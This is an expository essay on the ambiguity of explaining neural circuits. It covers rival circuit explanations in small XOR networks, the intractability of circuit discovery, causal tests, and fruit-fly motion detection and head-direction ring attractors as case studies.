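One match could be luck, so the experimenter tries every combination. There are four inputs to run and four to copy from, which makes 16 pairs. For each pair, the experimenter can swap p, q or both.

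The network and the program give the same output on all 48 swaps, so the interchange accuracy is 100%.

Swaps can also expose a wrong guess that recordings would miss. Units t and q have the same values on every input, so the experimenter might have supposed that t holds a AND b for this program. But overwriting t in the example above leaves the output at 0, where the program predicts 1. Over all 16 pairs, swapping t gives the predicted output 11 times (69%). Since t never affects the output, a middling score like this means little without something to compare it with.

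The two-case program passes too. If the experimenter places a AND NOT b in r, and b AND NOT a in s, all 48 swaps again match, because the output is 1 whenever r or s is on. Two different programs, one in each layer, therefore get perfect scores. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, and an experimenter who had thought of only one would have no reason to look for the other.

A circuit-first search would switch off units in all 32 possible combinations and keep the circuits that still compute XOR. There are three: the whole network, the network without t, and the network without t and q. The smallest consists of r, s and p. The experimenter must then say what p computes. Because r and s are never on together, the recordings are consistent with both r OR s and r XOR s. A swap that turned both on would show that p computes OR.

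### Counting the explanations of trained networks

In one small network trained on XOR, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 readings, where a reading gives each unit in the circuit a logical role, as with p above. That makes about 45,500 explanations.

The candidate-first search enumerated 56 XOR programs at that depth and tested only two of them. Both were present in the network, with a total of 159 perfect placements. A placement specifies which units hold each of the program's intermediate quantities.

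These totals don't show that candidate-first search is nearly 300 times less ambiguous. The circuit-first search allowed any reading that fitted, whereas the candidate-first search excluded 54 of the 56 programs before it began. If the other programs averaged as many placements as these two, the total would be about 4,450, but that is only a guess. The totals also count different things. A reading has to give every unit in the circuit a role, while a placement only has to locate the program's intermediate quantities, so one placement might correspond to many readings that differ in details the program doesn't specify.

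So some of the apparent precision came from testing only two programs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should report such a restriction so that readers can treat it as an assumption rather than a finding. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

The ambiguity grew quickly with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the layers, the median number of circuit-first explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of candidate-first placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one candidate-first placement, and none had only one circuit-first explanation.

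Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the ambiguity, which kept falling as the number of tasks rose to four. This is probably because a unit that serves several outputs has fewer plausible roles. The result gives some hope for large networks, which learn many tasks, but they are also much wider than the ones tested.

Méloux and colleagues also checked a larger network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and again found many valid circuits. Nobody could exhaustively search a whole network that takes in hundreds of pixels, so we don't know how its total compares with the XOR network's. But the result suggests that the problem isn't limited to two-input logic.

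### Many circuits may share a program

These totals could exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits can have different connections and still carry out the same steps. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so that after A B C D and later A B C, they would produce D. The researchers ran an automatic circuit search with tokens from several frequency ranges, from common to rare, and obtained 75 circuits.

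Repeated searches with the same kind of token gave different circuits, so much of the variety among the circuits came from the search. The circuits looked specialised because those for rare tokens were larger and each range had connections that the others lacked, but these connections also helped with tokens from the other ranges. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the ranges was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between common and rare tokens also worked.

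Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests did find two distinct mechanisms in these networks. The researchers did not look for specialisation at particular text positions or inside individual components, so finer differences between common and rare tokens remain possible.

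Separately trained networks can differ more. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks to report whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd, which amounts to applying XOR repeatedly. All 30 were always right. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of units that carried the answer, meaning that swapping those units' activity changed the output as predicted more than 90% of the time. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Equally accurate networks can therefore store the same quantity differently, though they may still run the same program.

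### Why nobody can do this for a large network

Exhaustive counting soon becomes impossible as networks grow. A network of 100 units has about 10^30 subsets, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that many versions of the search are intractable, so almost certainly no method can always solve them quickly, even one that avoids checking every subset.

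"Quickly" here means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. For most of the hard searches, the proofs show that a quick method would also solve a large family of famous problems that computer scientists have failed to solve quickly for decades. The results depend on exactly what the researcher asks for:

| What the researcher wants to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|
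| A circuit within a size limit that reproduces the output on one input | Intractable |
| A circuit within a size limit that reproduces the output on every input | Intractable, and in a harder class |
| The number of circuits that reproduce the output | Intractable |
| A small set of neurons that makes the network give another input's output when activity is copied into it | Intractable |
| A circuit that reproduces the output on one input, with at least one neuron it can't do without | Tractable |
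| Neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and not to another | Tractable |

Finding a circuit that works on every input is harder, because even checking a proposed circuit may mean trying a huge number of inputs. The search is still hard when restricted to shallow networks, and finding a circuit guaranteed only to be close to the smallest is also intractable.

Finding a circuit with one known essential neuron is tractable. The search starts with the whole network, which reproduces its own output, and switches off neurons one at a time. If the output is wrong once all of them are off, it must first go wrong at some step. The neurons that were on just before that step form a working circuit, and the one switched off at that step is essential to it. But the circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful.

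Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of a popular automatic method. The method tests components one at a time and removes each one if doing so barely changes the output. It is fast, so it probably can't solve the intractable problems, but it is well suited to finding circuits with at least one essential part. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops search methods that provably find circuits with weaker guarantees of this sort.

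The results concern the worst case, so they do not show that circuit discovery is hopeless. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. Some of the searches that concern a single input can also be translated into a standard logic problem, and existing solvers for that problem often work well in practice.

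The results also don't show that an explanation is ambiguous, since a network could have exactly one smallest circuit that nobody can find. The XOR networks had the opposite problem, with thousands of explanations that were easy to find. The results don't show that candidate-first search is easy either, because finding where a program sits in a network may take a large search. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that starting from a specified algorithm reduces the computation enough for the search to be used on large language models, but that the search can't find an algorithm nobody specified.

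### Choosing the simplest explanation

When many explanations fit, a natural response is to choose the simplest. Researchers need some such preference, because anyone can add a step that doesn't affect the output and call the result a new explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks without first naming their programs. It doesn't require minimal circuits, because finding them is intractable, so it allows circuits that are not unique.

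However, there are several ways to measure simplicity. In the made-up network, the smallest circuit is r, s and p, so the two-case program is simpler by circuit size. But the either-but-not-both program is shorter to write, with four operations (OR, AND, NOT, AND) against five. If AND NOT counts as a single operation, both programs have three. Which program is simpler therefore depends on what the researcher counts, and no fact about the network determines which count is right.

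Preferring the simplest circuit can also produce a tie. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a network copies its input X into two units, A and B, and outputs A OR B. Either unit alone is enough to reproduce the output, so there are two smallest circuits. Since A and B play identical roles, there is no reasonable basis for choosing between them, and either circuit would be a wrong account of the network, which uses both.

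The rule sometimes works better on real networks. A study by He and colleagues looked at language models that had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They took five existing copies of one model, which differed only in the random starting point of their training, and searched all 10,296 pairs of each copy's 144 attention heads. In each copy, exactly one pair was enough to carry the answer. But under a stricter test, which required swaps to succeed 95% of the time, some copies needed three heads. Finding the right heads also doesn't show how they compute the answer.

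### Stricter causal tests

New interventions can distinguish between explanations when simplicity can't. In the example with A and B, suppose the input is 0 and the experimenter sets A to 1. The network outputs 1, but if only B mattered, it would output 0. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation that only A matters, which leaves only the explanation that includes both units. These are interchange interventions, which give a unit the value it has on the other input, and they distinguish between these explanations when switching units off does not.

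But all 159 placements in the XOR network had already passed the swaps perfectly, so repeating the same swaps would not eliminate any of them, and the experimenter would need a different kind of test. For the made-up network, the experimenter could require a program to account for every unit and connection. Neither of the short programs does this, and the only description that passes is the list of all five units' operations. That list is short enough to understand, but an exact description of a large network would be too long for anyone to understand.

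He and colleagues prove a general limit on what more experiments can achieve. Suppose a researcher wants to establish a claim about a network's mechanism, with a probability of at most α of asserting it wrongly. The average number of trials is at least:

ln(1/α) / D*

Here D* is the average evidence per trial against the rival mechanism that is hardest to rule out, using the best mix of the available experiments. Evidence is the natural logarithm of the factor by which Bayes' rule multiplies the odds. If α is 5%, ln(1/α) is about 3, so a researcher who gains 0.1 per trial will need at least 30 trials. If some rival predicts exactly the same results, D* is zero, and no number of trials will establish the claim.

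They illustrate this with two networks that have identical outputs, one with feedback between its units and one without. Inputs and outputs provide no evidence about which is which. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four gives the same odds after about four.

The right measurements can therefore settle some questions with little effort. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, He and colleagues certified 220 of the 223 claims about circuits that they tested. One such claim is that two heads are enough to carry a recalled fact in one model, while another model needs three. Showing that a particular program is the only one that fits would be much harder, because the researcher would have to rule out every rival, including those nobody has thought of.

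Stricter scoring also helps. In many studies, researchers test a circuit with all the outgoing connections of its selected parts, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Another safeguard is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this for BERT, an early language model, by training simple classifiers to predict a film review's sentiment from BERT's activity. The classifiers did better than chance at every layer, but not significantly better than classifiers trained on randomised copies of BERT. High interchange accuracy can also mislead, because a sufficiently flexible alignment map can make a program fit a network that doesn't run it.

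### Settling for a useful explanation

Méloux and colleagues also consider dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique. For some purposes, an explanation may only need to predict what the network will do or help someone change it. If a thousand explanations give the same prediction for what happens when a unit is removed, an engineer who wants to remove that unit doesn't have to choose between them.

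The difficulty comes when the explanations disagree about a case that nobody has tested. In the smallest circuit of the made-up network, it makes no difference whether p computes OR or XOR as long as r and s are never on together. If later training changed r so that both were sometimes on, the two explanations would predict different outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that an explanation can score well on a practical benchmark for reasons unrelated to the network's mechanism, so tests of usefulness need comparisons with random networks too.

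The paper recommends that when several explanations fit equally well, researchers report all of them. I think this is the right policy, and it would make the drawbacks of a short candidate list easier to see. But it doesn't settle which program the circuit runs, and for a large network the full set may be impossible to list.

### How quickly a network learns related tasks

Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, proposes a different kind of evidence, which is how long the network takes to learn a related function. Suppose a network has learned to compute 2x + 2. It might double the input and then add 2, or it might add 1 and then double. If it is then trained to compute 4x + 2, a network that doubles first only has to change its multiplier from 2 to 4. A network that adds first has to change both numbers, because 4x + 2 equals 4(x + ½). For 4x + 4, which equals 4(x + 1), the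 network that adds first has fewer numbers to change. Morrison expects learning to take longer when more numbers have to change.

The same idea could apply to XOR. The either-but-not-both program already computes a OR b, and the two-case program already computes a AND NOT b, so each might make a different new task easier to learn. But the made-up network computes both quantities, so it might not learn either task more easily than the other.

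*Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm* (Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters, 2025) tried the arithmetic test on 100 small networks. It used six pairs of new tasks, from 4x + 2 against 4x + 4 up to 20x + 2 against 20x + 20, and assigned a program to a network if at least five pairs favored that program. It assigned "double, then add" to 13 networks, "add, then double" to 54, and neither to the other 33.

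Morrison and colleagues calculate that if every comparison were a coin toss, about 22% of networks would receive a program by luck, so 67 out of 100 is far too many to be chance. But the six pairs are very similar, so a network that learned a large constant easily would probably give the same result on all of them. The calculation is good evidence that the networks differ in how they learn, but weaker evidence that they run different programs.

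The researchers found little inside the networks to support the assignments. They could read both x + 1 and 2x perfectly from every layer, which is unsurprising because each is a linear function of the input. Neither the networks' activity nor their weights reliably showed which program the test would assign. In two further experiments, on networks that classify shapes in images, the test divided most of the networks into those that detect a group of shapes jointly and those that detect each shape separately, but the standard analyses did not reveal this division.

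They also built a tiny network by hand whose parts clearly double the input and then add 2. Under an ordinary learning rule, the test gave the right answer. Under another rule, which also pushed the weights towards one another, the test gave "add, then double", even though the network was identical at the start of both tests. If a network's program is the steps it takes from input to output, the program can't depend on how someone later trains the network, so the second answer was wrong.

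Morrison and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but leave open the option of letting learning speed define what program a network runs. The program would then depend partly on the learning rule. This definition might suit a psychologist who wants to know how an animal will adapt to new tasks, but it changes the meaning of "program" and doesn't show what steps the circuit carries out now. The test also needs candidate programs in advance, can't be used on a circuit that no longer learns, and might require too much training data for the largest language models.

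## Motion detection in the fly: two rival programs

Biologists proposed two programs for detecting motion decades before anyone mapped the fruit fly circuit that does it. A single light receptor responds the same way whether a bar crosses from the left or the right, so the circuit has to compare neighbouring points over time to detect direction. According to *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion* (Borst, Haag and Mauss, 2019), any such circuit needs inputs from at least two points, must delay one relative to the other, and must combine them in some way other than adding. If it only added them, its total response over time would be the same for both directions.

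Hassenstein and Reichardt proposed their program in 1956 to explain how a beetle turned as it walked on a spherical maze. Let A and B be the brightness signals from two neighbouring points, with A on the left, and let τ be a short delay. The detector's response at time t is:

R(t) = A(t−τ)B(t) − A(t)B(t−τ)

Suppose the delay is one time step, and each signal is 1 when a bright spot is at that point and 0 otherwise. A spot moving right reaches A at step 1 and B at step 2. At step 2, the delayed signal from A arrives at the same time as the new signal from B, so the first product is 1, the second is 0, and the response is 1. A spot moving left reaches B first, so the second product is 1 and the response is −1. If the spot takes three steps to get from one point to the other, the delayed signal from the first point has ended before the spot reaches the second, and the response is 0. The detector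 therefore responds most strongly to a particular speed.

Barlow and Levick proposed the rival program in 1965, after recording from cells in the rabbit's retina. In their detector, a delayed signal from B vetoes the signal from A:

R(t) = A(t) AND NOT B(t−τ)

A spot moving right reaches A at step 1, when there is no veto, so the response is 1. A spot moving left reaches B at step 1 and A at step 2, when the delayed veto arrives, so the response is 0.

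### How to tell them apart

The Hassenstein–Reichardt detector subtracts one product from another, and a cell that comes before the subtraction would carry only one of them. For a spot moving at the right speed, a cell that computes A(t−τ)B(t) gives the same answers as the Barlow–Levick detector, 1 for rightward motion and 0 for leftward. But the programs differ on single flashes:

| Stimulus | Multiplication | Veto |
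|---|---|---|
| Flash at A only | 0 | 1 |
| Flash at B only | 0 | 0 |
| A, then B (rightward) | 1 | 1 |
| B, then A (leftward) | 0 | 0 |

Under multiplication, the response to the rightward sequence is larger than the sum of the responses to each flash alone (1 against 0), which neuroscientists call preferred-direction enhancement. The response to the leftward sequence equals the sum. Under the veto, the response to the rightward sequence equals the sum (1 against 1), and the response to the leftward sequence is smaller (0 against 1), which is called null-direction suppression. Real cells may respond weakly to single flashes under either program, so experimenters compare the response to each sequence with the sum of the separate responses instead of looking for exact zeros.

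The programs also require different cells. Enhancement needs a slow input from the side that preferred motion reaches first, while suppression needs a slow, inhibitory input from the far side. Researchers with these programs in mind knew to look for input cells that view neighbouring points and respond at different speeds. They could then check which side the slow cell was on and whether it excited or inhibited its target.

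### Finding the detector cells

In the 1970s, researchers found large tangential cells in the fly's visual system whose voltage rises for motion in one direction and falls for motion in the opposite direction, like the output of the full Hassenstein–Reichardt detector. But these cells combine signals from much of the visual field, so the detectors had to be further upstream. The fly's visual system consists of repeated columns, one for each point in view. Each column contains more than 60 cell types in just one layer, and most of the cells were too small to record from.

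Genetic tools eventually solved this problem by letting researchers block chosen cell types or make them glow when active. Borst and colleagues describe how these tools led to two cell types: T4, which responds to moving bright edges, and T5, which responds to moving dark ones. Each type has four subtypes, which prefer different directions. None of their known input cells responds selectively to direction, so the computation must happen in T4 and T5. When experimenters block both types, the tangential cells stop responding to motion.

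Researchers also found the subtraction step. T4 and T5 cells excite tangential cells directly, and they also excite inhibitory cells that suppress tangential cells with the opposite preference. When experimenters silenced a group of these inhibitory cells, tangential cells still responded to preferred motion, but their voltage no longer dropped during opposite motion.

### What the wiring settled

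Takemura, Nern and colleagues (2017), in *The comprehensive connectome of a neural substrate for 'ON' motion detection*, mapped T4's inputs using an electron microscope. Proofreaders and annotators spent about 10,000 hours on a piece of tissue that contained seven columns. Eight cell types supply more than 96% of T4's input synapses, and most of them connect at particular places along its branches:

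| Place on T4 | Main input cells | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Side that preferred motion reaches first | Mi9 and other T4 cells | Unclear for Mi9, excitatory for T4 |
| Middle | Mi1 and Tm3 (51% of synapses) | Excitatory |
| Far side | Mi4, C3 and CT1 | Inhibitory |

The map contained the inhibitory cells on the far side that the Barlow–Levick detector requires. It also contained Mi9 and the neighbouring T4 cells, either of which could provide the extra input for the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector. The map therefore did not show which program the cell used.

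The map also left out the delays. Signals reach the inhibitory cells by a longer route, but the extra synapses alone would delay them too little to explain T4's preferred speed. Mi9 releases glutamate, which can excite or inhibit cells in flies depending on the receptor, so Takemura and colleagues could not tell from the map whether Mi9 excites or inhibits T4.

An earlier map had pointed to Mi1 and Tm3 as the detector's two inputs. In about 70% of cases, a small offset between the points they view lined up with T4's preferred direction. Other researchers found that Mi1 responds about 15 milliseconds later than Tm3, which is probably too short a delay. Takemura and colleagues could not reproduce the offset, but they could not rule it out because many Tm3 cells extended beyond the mapped tissue.

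*Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* quotes a book that uses the 2017 map to show how hard neuroscience is, because even a map with excitatory and inhibitory synapses marked did not show which of the two models was correct. That description of the map is fair, but recordings from the year before had already suggested that both models were correct.

The map was still useful. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* credits wiring maps of T4 and T5 with launching a decade of experiments, because they identified the cells involved and suggested mechanisms to test. *Comparisons between the ON- and OFF-edge motion pathways in the Drosophila brain* later confirmed the findings on T4 and added a full list of T5's inputs.

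### Both effects in the same cell

In *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly*, Haag, Arenz and colleagues (2016) used a telescope to flash light at single points in the fly's field of view, and measured calcium in individual T4 cells that prefer upward motion. Each flash lasted about half a second. A cell's response to flashes at three neighbouring points in sequence was larger than the sum of its responses to the separate flashes when the sequence ran from bottom to top, and smaller than that sum when it ran from top to bottom.

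Pairs of flashes at the bottom of the cell's view produced only enhancement, pairs at the top produced only suppression, and pairs in the middle produced both. Haag and colleagues also varied the time between flashes and found that enhancement was greatest at a delay of about 500 milliseconds.

They proposed a detector with three inputs. In their simulation, the response is:

R = (1 + 5E)(1 + 5D) / (1 + 10S)

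D is the direct signal from the middle, E is a delayed signal from the side that preferred motion reaches first, and S is a delayed signal from the far side. Suppose each signal is either fully on (1) or off (0). The response is then 1 at rest, and a flash in the middle raises it to 6. Upward motion makes E and D coincide, which gives 6 × 6 = 36. Downward motion makes S and D coincide, which gives 6/11, or about 0.5.

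So neither of the original programs was right by itself. The list of candidates included both operations, but not the detector that combines them. The Hassenstein–Reichardt and Barlow–Levick detectors each have two inputs, which may be why researchers considered explanations based on just two cell types, Mi1 and Tm3.

The simulations also suggest why the suppression went unnoticed for so long. With moving stripes, a simulated T4 cell that used only enhancement or only suppression responded almost as strongly to the wrong direction as to the right one, while the three-input version hardly responded to the wrong direction. But after the subtraction, simulated tangential cells behaved much the same under all three versions. Decades of recordings from real tangential cells had agreed with the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, but they were a poor test of what happened earlier in the circuit.

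Even with both candidates in mind, experimenters could miss one of the effects. A 2015 study concluded that enhancement was the only mechanism, but Haag and colleagues argue that its method, flashing two points at the same time, could not distinguish between the possibilities. They also found that very wide bars hide suppression. T4 barely responds to a flash of a wide bar, so there is almost nothing to suppress.

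Later recordings supported the three-input detector. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* reports both effects in all four subtypes of T4 and T5. The speeds of T4's input cells also fit the detector. Mi1 and Tm3, in the middle, respond quickly, while Mi9 and Mi4, on opposite sides, respond slowly.

### How one neuron multiplies

It was still unclear how a single cell could multiply two signals. Borst and colleagues describe a possible answer for T4, proposed in *A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision*. Mi9 is active in the dark and becomes inactive when light reaches its point in the visual field. If Mi9 inhibits T4 by holding channels open in T4's membrane, a moving bright edge will first cause those channels to close. Less current then leaks out, so the excitation that arrives next from Mi1 and Tm3 has a larger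 effect.

Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, tested this in living flies. Their model treats T4's voltage as a weighted average. Each type of channel pulls the voltage towards its own value, E, with a strength equal to its conductance, g, which measures how easily current flows through it. Leaving out the inhibitory cells on the far side, the formula is:

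V = (E_inh × g_inh + E_exc × g_exc + E_leak × g_leak) / (g_inh + g_exc + g_leak)

In their model, Mi9's channels pull towards −71 millivolts, the excitatory channels towards −21, and a constant leak towards −65. For illustration, take conductances of 1 for Mi9 and 0.5 for excitation when they are on, and 0.5 for the leak:

| Mi9 | Excitation | Voltage (mV) | Change from darkness (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|
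| On | Off | −69 | 0 |
| Off | Off | −65 | +4 |
| On | On | −57 | +12 |
| Off | On | −43 | +26 |

Switching Mi9 off adds 4 millivolts and excitation adds 12, but together they add 26, rather than the 16 that simple addition would give. No step in the cell multiplies exactly, but the two events together have more than the sum of their separate effects, which is the property that matters for detecting motion.

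The measurements agreed with this account. Glutamate lowered T4's electrical resistance by about 25%. When a bright edge moved in the preferred direction, the resistance rose to about 147% of its starting value just before the voltage rose. The resistance did not rise for bright edges moving the other way, or for dark edges.

Groschner and colleagues then genetically reduced the amount of glutamate receptor in T4 cells. For edges moving 60 degrees away from the preferred direction, normal cells gave about 73% of their full response, while the altered cells gave about 90%. Flies with less of the receptor in both T4 and T5 turned too strongly in response to moving bright edges, but not dark ones, and could not keep a dark bar in front of them as they walked. This is strong evidence that the mechanism matters to the fly, because changing one molecule had the expected effects in both the cell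 and the animal.

The calcium recordings clearly show enhancement, but Borst and colleagues cite one study that found no enhancement in T4's voltage and another that found neither enhancement nor suppression, so the step from voltage to calcium might create some of the effect. The explanation for T4 also doesn't directly apply to T5, whose slow input on the corresponding side releases an excitatory chemical. *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior* says only that direction selectivity "may involve" both enhancement and suppression.

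Other parts of the circuit also affect direction selectivity. In *Distribution and voltage dependence of ion channels shape single-neuron computations*, Vieira, Deistler and colleagues (2026) found sodium channels in the axons of T4 and T5 that can stay partly open over a range of voltages. In their simulations, the resulting current sharpens the cells' preference for one direction. A wiring map doesn't show these channels or their behaviour. *Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila* reports that blocking either of two feedback cell types, C2 and C3, makes T4 less selective. The three-input detector summarises the main steps well, but it doesn't explain why T4 has eight types of input cell.

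### Training a network that has the fly's wiring

The motion circuit was also a good place to test whether a computer could work out what each cell does from the wiring and a description of the task. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built an artificial network with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They fixed which neurons connect, how many synapses each connection has, and whether each connection excites or inhibits. They inferred the last of these mainly from gene activity and guessed it for a few cell types.

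That left 734 numbers to train: a resting voltage and a response time for each cell type, and a strength for each type of connection. Without the wiring or the assumption that columns repeat, there would have been about 2.2 billion. Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network to estimate how each part of the image was moving in clips from an animated film. A second network converted the cells' activity into these estimates, but it received the activity from only one moment at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself.

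The researchers trained 50 versions of the network without using recordings of neurons, then compared the versions' activity with results from 26 earlier studies. The typical prediction across the versions was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference for light or dark was known, and the version that did best on the task got 30 right. The networks correctly predicted that T4 detects moving bright edges, that T5 detects moving dark edges, and that the main input cells to T4 and T5 do not detect direction.

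Removing parts of the information showed what each part contributed:

| What the model had | Prefers light or dark? | Detects direction? | Which direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and training on the task | Good | Good | Good |
| Full wiring, random values for the 734 numbers | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Training, with known connections and signs but no synapse counts | Good | Good | Poor |
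| Training, with only a list of which cell types connect | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Wiring and signs were therefore enough to predict whether a cell prefers light or dark, but not how it responds to motion. The task supplied much of the missing information. It also limited what the researchers could discover, because they had to know, or guess, that the circuit detects motion before they could train the network.

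### How much wiring determines

Networks with the same wiring, trained on the same task, still developed different mechanisms. In the fly, T4c cells prefer upward motion. Among the 50 trained networks, T4c cells preferred upward motion in one group, downward motion in another, and neither in a third. The average task error was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group, a difference of less than half a percent. This was probably possible because the second network trained alongside the first and could learn to interpret T4c's activity either way.

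In the networks where T4c preferred downward motion, Mi4 and Mi9 had also swapped their preferences for light and dark. If an experimenter records T4c and discards the networks that get its direction wrong, the remaining networks also get Mi4 and Mi9 right. Trained networks can therefore suggest several candidate mechanisms and show which recording would distinguish them.

Lappalainen and colleagues tested when wiring is most informative by training artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits. They copied each network's wiring, but not the strengths of its connections, into a new network and trained that on the same task. The activity of matching units in the two networks had a typical correlation of 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. When they also gave the new network rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9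 at every level of connectivity. These results are encouraging because brains have sparse connections, but the simulated networks had none of the extra chemistry of a real brain.

Other work suggests that wiring leaves much about a circuit undetermined. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, note that models of spiking neurons remain underconstrained even with the best available wiring data. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) describes a network that has the wiring of a whole fly brain and one adjustable strength for each connection. The network learned to add numbers such as 38 and 45. This doesn't show that the fly's brain runs an addition program, because a network's success at a task is weak evidence about what the animal's circuit does if researchers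 can adjust every connection.

*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) uses a stricter model, in which training can't make any connection stronger than its synapse count. Despite the title, the model's performance doesn't come from the wiring alone, because training still adjusts the connection strengths within that limit.

### Using trained networks to suggest mechanisms

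Trained networks can suggest candidates that nobody has thought of. The models of Lappalainen and colleagues predicted that a cell type called TmY3 might detect motion through a separate pathway from T4 and T5. Researchers can also find candidates by studying the wiring directly. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) examined the connections of six other cell types and predicted that they help the fly see shapes by responding to the orientation of what is in view. Both predictions are hypotheses for experimenters to test.

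A network can predict activity well and still suggest the wrong mechanism. Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* (2022) describes a study in which Genkin and Engel fitted flexible models to artificial data from a system they already understood. Some of the models that predicted new data best were the furthest from the system's real dynamics. Genkin and Engel then fitted models to different samples of the data and kept only the features the models shared. This method recovered the system's real dynamics, because only real features recur across samples.

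Several later studies of the fly network address similar concerns. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) warns that individual trained versions can differ from the cells' known behaviour, so a mechanism found in only one version may not exist in the fly. *The (Butter)fly Dream* (2026) uses all 50 versions and compares them with an untrained network that has the same wiring. *FlyHack* (2026) compares the fly network with ordinary image networks trained on the same task, but cautions that this can't isolate the effect of the wiring because the networks also differ in other ways.

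Agreement among the versions is also limited evidence, because they all share the same assumptions. In the networks of Lappalainen and colleagues, each neuron adds up its inputs, so switching off an inhibitory input can't amplify an excitatory one as it does in T4. The networks showed suppression but no enhancement in T4's voltage, which matches some of the recordings. But training more versions could not have produced the mechanism that Groschner and colleagues measured.

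## The fly's sense of direction and the location of sounds: two theories that came before the recordings

A rat's brain contains head-direction cells, each of which fires rapidly only when the rat faces a particular way. Each cell responds over a range of about 90 degrees around its preferred direction, which might be north for one cell and southwest for another. The preferred direction stays the same as the rat moves around a room, so the cell can't simply be responding to the sight of an object. It also persists for a while after the lights go out, though it gradually drifts. When one cell's preferred direction shifts, the others shift by the same angle.

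*A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction* (Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues, 1995) proposed a program that would explain these facts, which theorists call a ring attractor. An attractor is a pattern of activity that a network returns to after a disturbance. Here the patterns form a ring, one for each direction. Nobody knew how the rat's cells connect to one another, and the best tests of the theory came about twenty years later, in the fruit fly.

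### How a ring holds a direction and moves it

The cells can be pictured in a circle, ordered by preferred direction. Each cell excites its neighbours and inhibits cells farther away. A group of neighbouring active cells therefore keep one another active and silence the rest, so the activity settles into a single "bump", whose position represents the animal's heading.

A made-up ring of four neurons, N, E, S and W, shows how this works. Each neuron receives a constant input of 5. An active neuron also adds half its activity to its own input, subtracts half from the input of each neighbour, and subtracts one and a half times its activity from the input of the neuron opposite. A neuron whose total input is negative stays silent. Suppose N is at 7, E is at 3, and the other two are silent:

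Input to N = 5 + 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 3 = 7

Input to E = 5 − 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 3

Input to S = 5 − 1.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 3 = −7

Input to W = 5 − 0.5 × 7 − 1.5 × 3 = −3

The inputs to N and E equal their current activity, so their activity stays the same and the ring stores a heading of about 23 degrees east of north. The same holds for 6 and 4, or any other pair that adds up to 10, so the ring can store every direction between north and east. By symmetry, it can store every other direction too.

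To move the bump, Skaggs and colleagues added two sets of rotation cells, one for left turns and one for right. Later researchers call these cells shifters, or shift neurons. Each one fires only when it receives input at the same time from the direction cell at its point on the ring and from the vestibular system, the balance organs of the inner ear. The right-turn neuron paired with N therefore fires only when the animal is facing roughly north and turning right, and it excites the next direction cell to the right, E.

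Suppose a brief right turn adds 2 to E, so N is at 7 and E is at 5. The input to each is now 1 less than its activity, so N falls to 6 and E to 4. The total is back to 10, but the heading has moved to about 34 degrees. The right-turn neuron paired with E also excites S, but S is too strongly inhibited to fire. Faster turns produce stronger pushes, so if the connections have the right strength, the bump turns at the same rate as the animal.

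Errors would build up without outside correction, so the model also includes cells that respond to a landmark at a given angle from the animal's nose. These cells connect weakly to every direction cell, and a connection strengthens when both its cells are active at the same time. A landmark that always lies in the same direction therefore gains a strong influence over the bump, while one whose direction keeps changing does not.

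Zhang (1996), in *Representation of spatial orientation by the intrinsic dynamics*, proposed a single ring in which the turning signal changes the strengths of the connections so that they push the bump to one side. This ring doesn't need shift neurons.

The theory of Skaggs and colleagues implies that:

- there is only one bump, however many landmarks the animal can see
- the bump stays in place when the animal stands still in the dark
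- the bump passes through neighbouring positions as the animal turns
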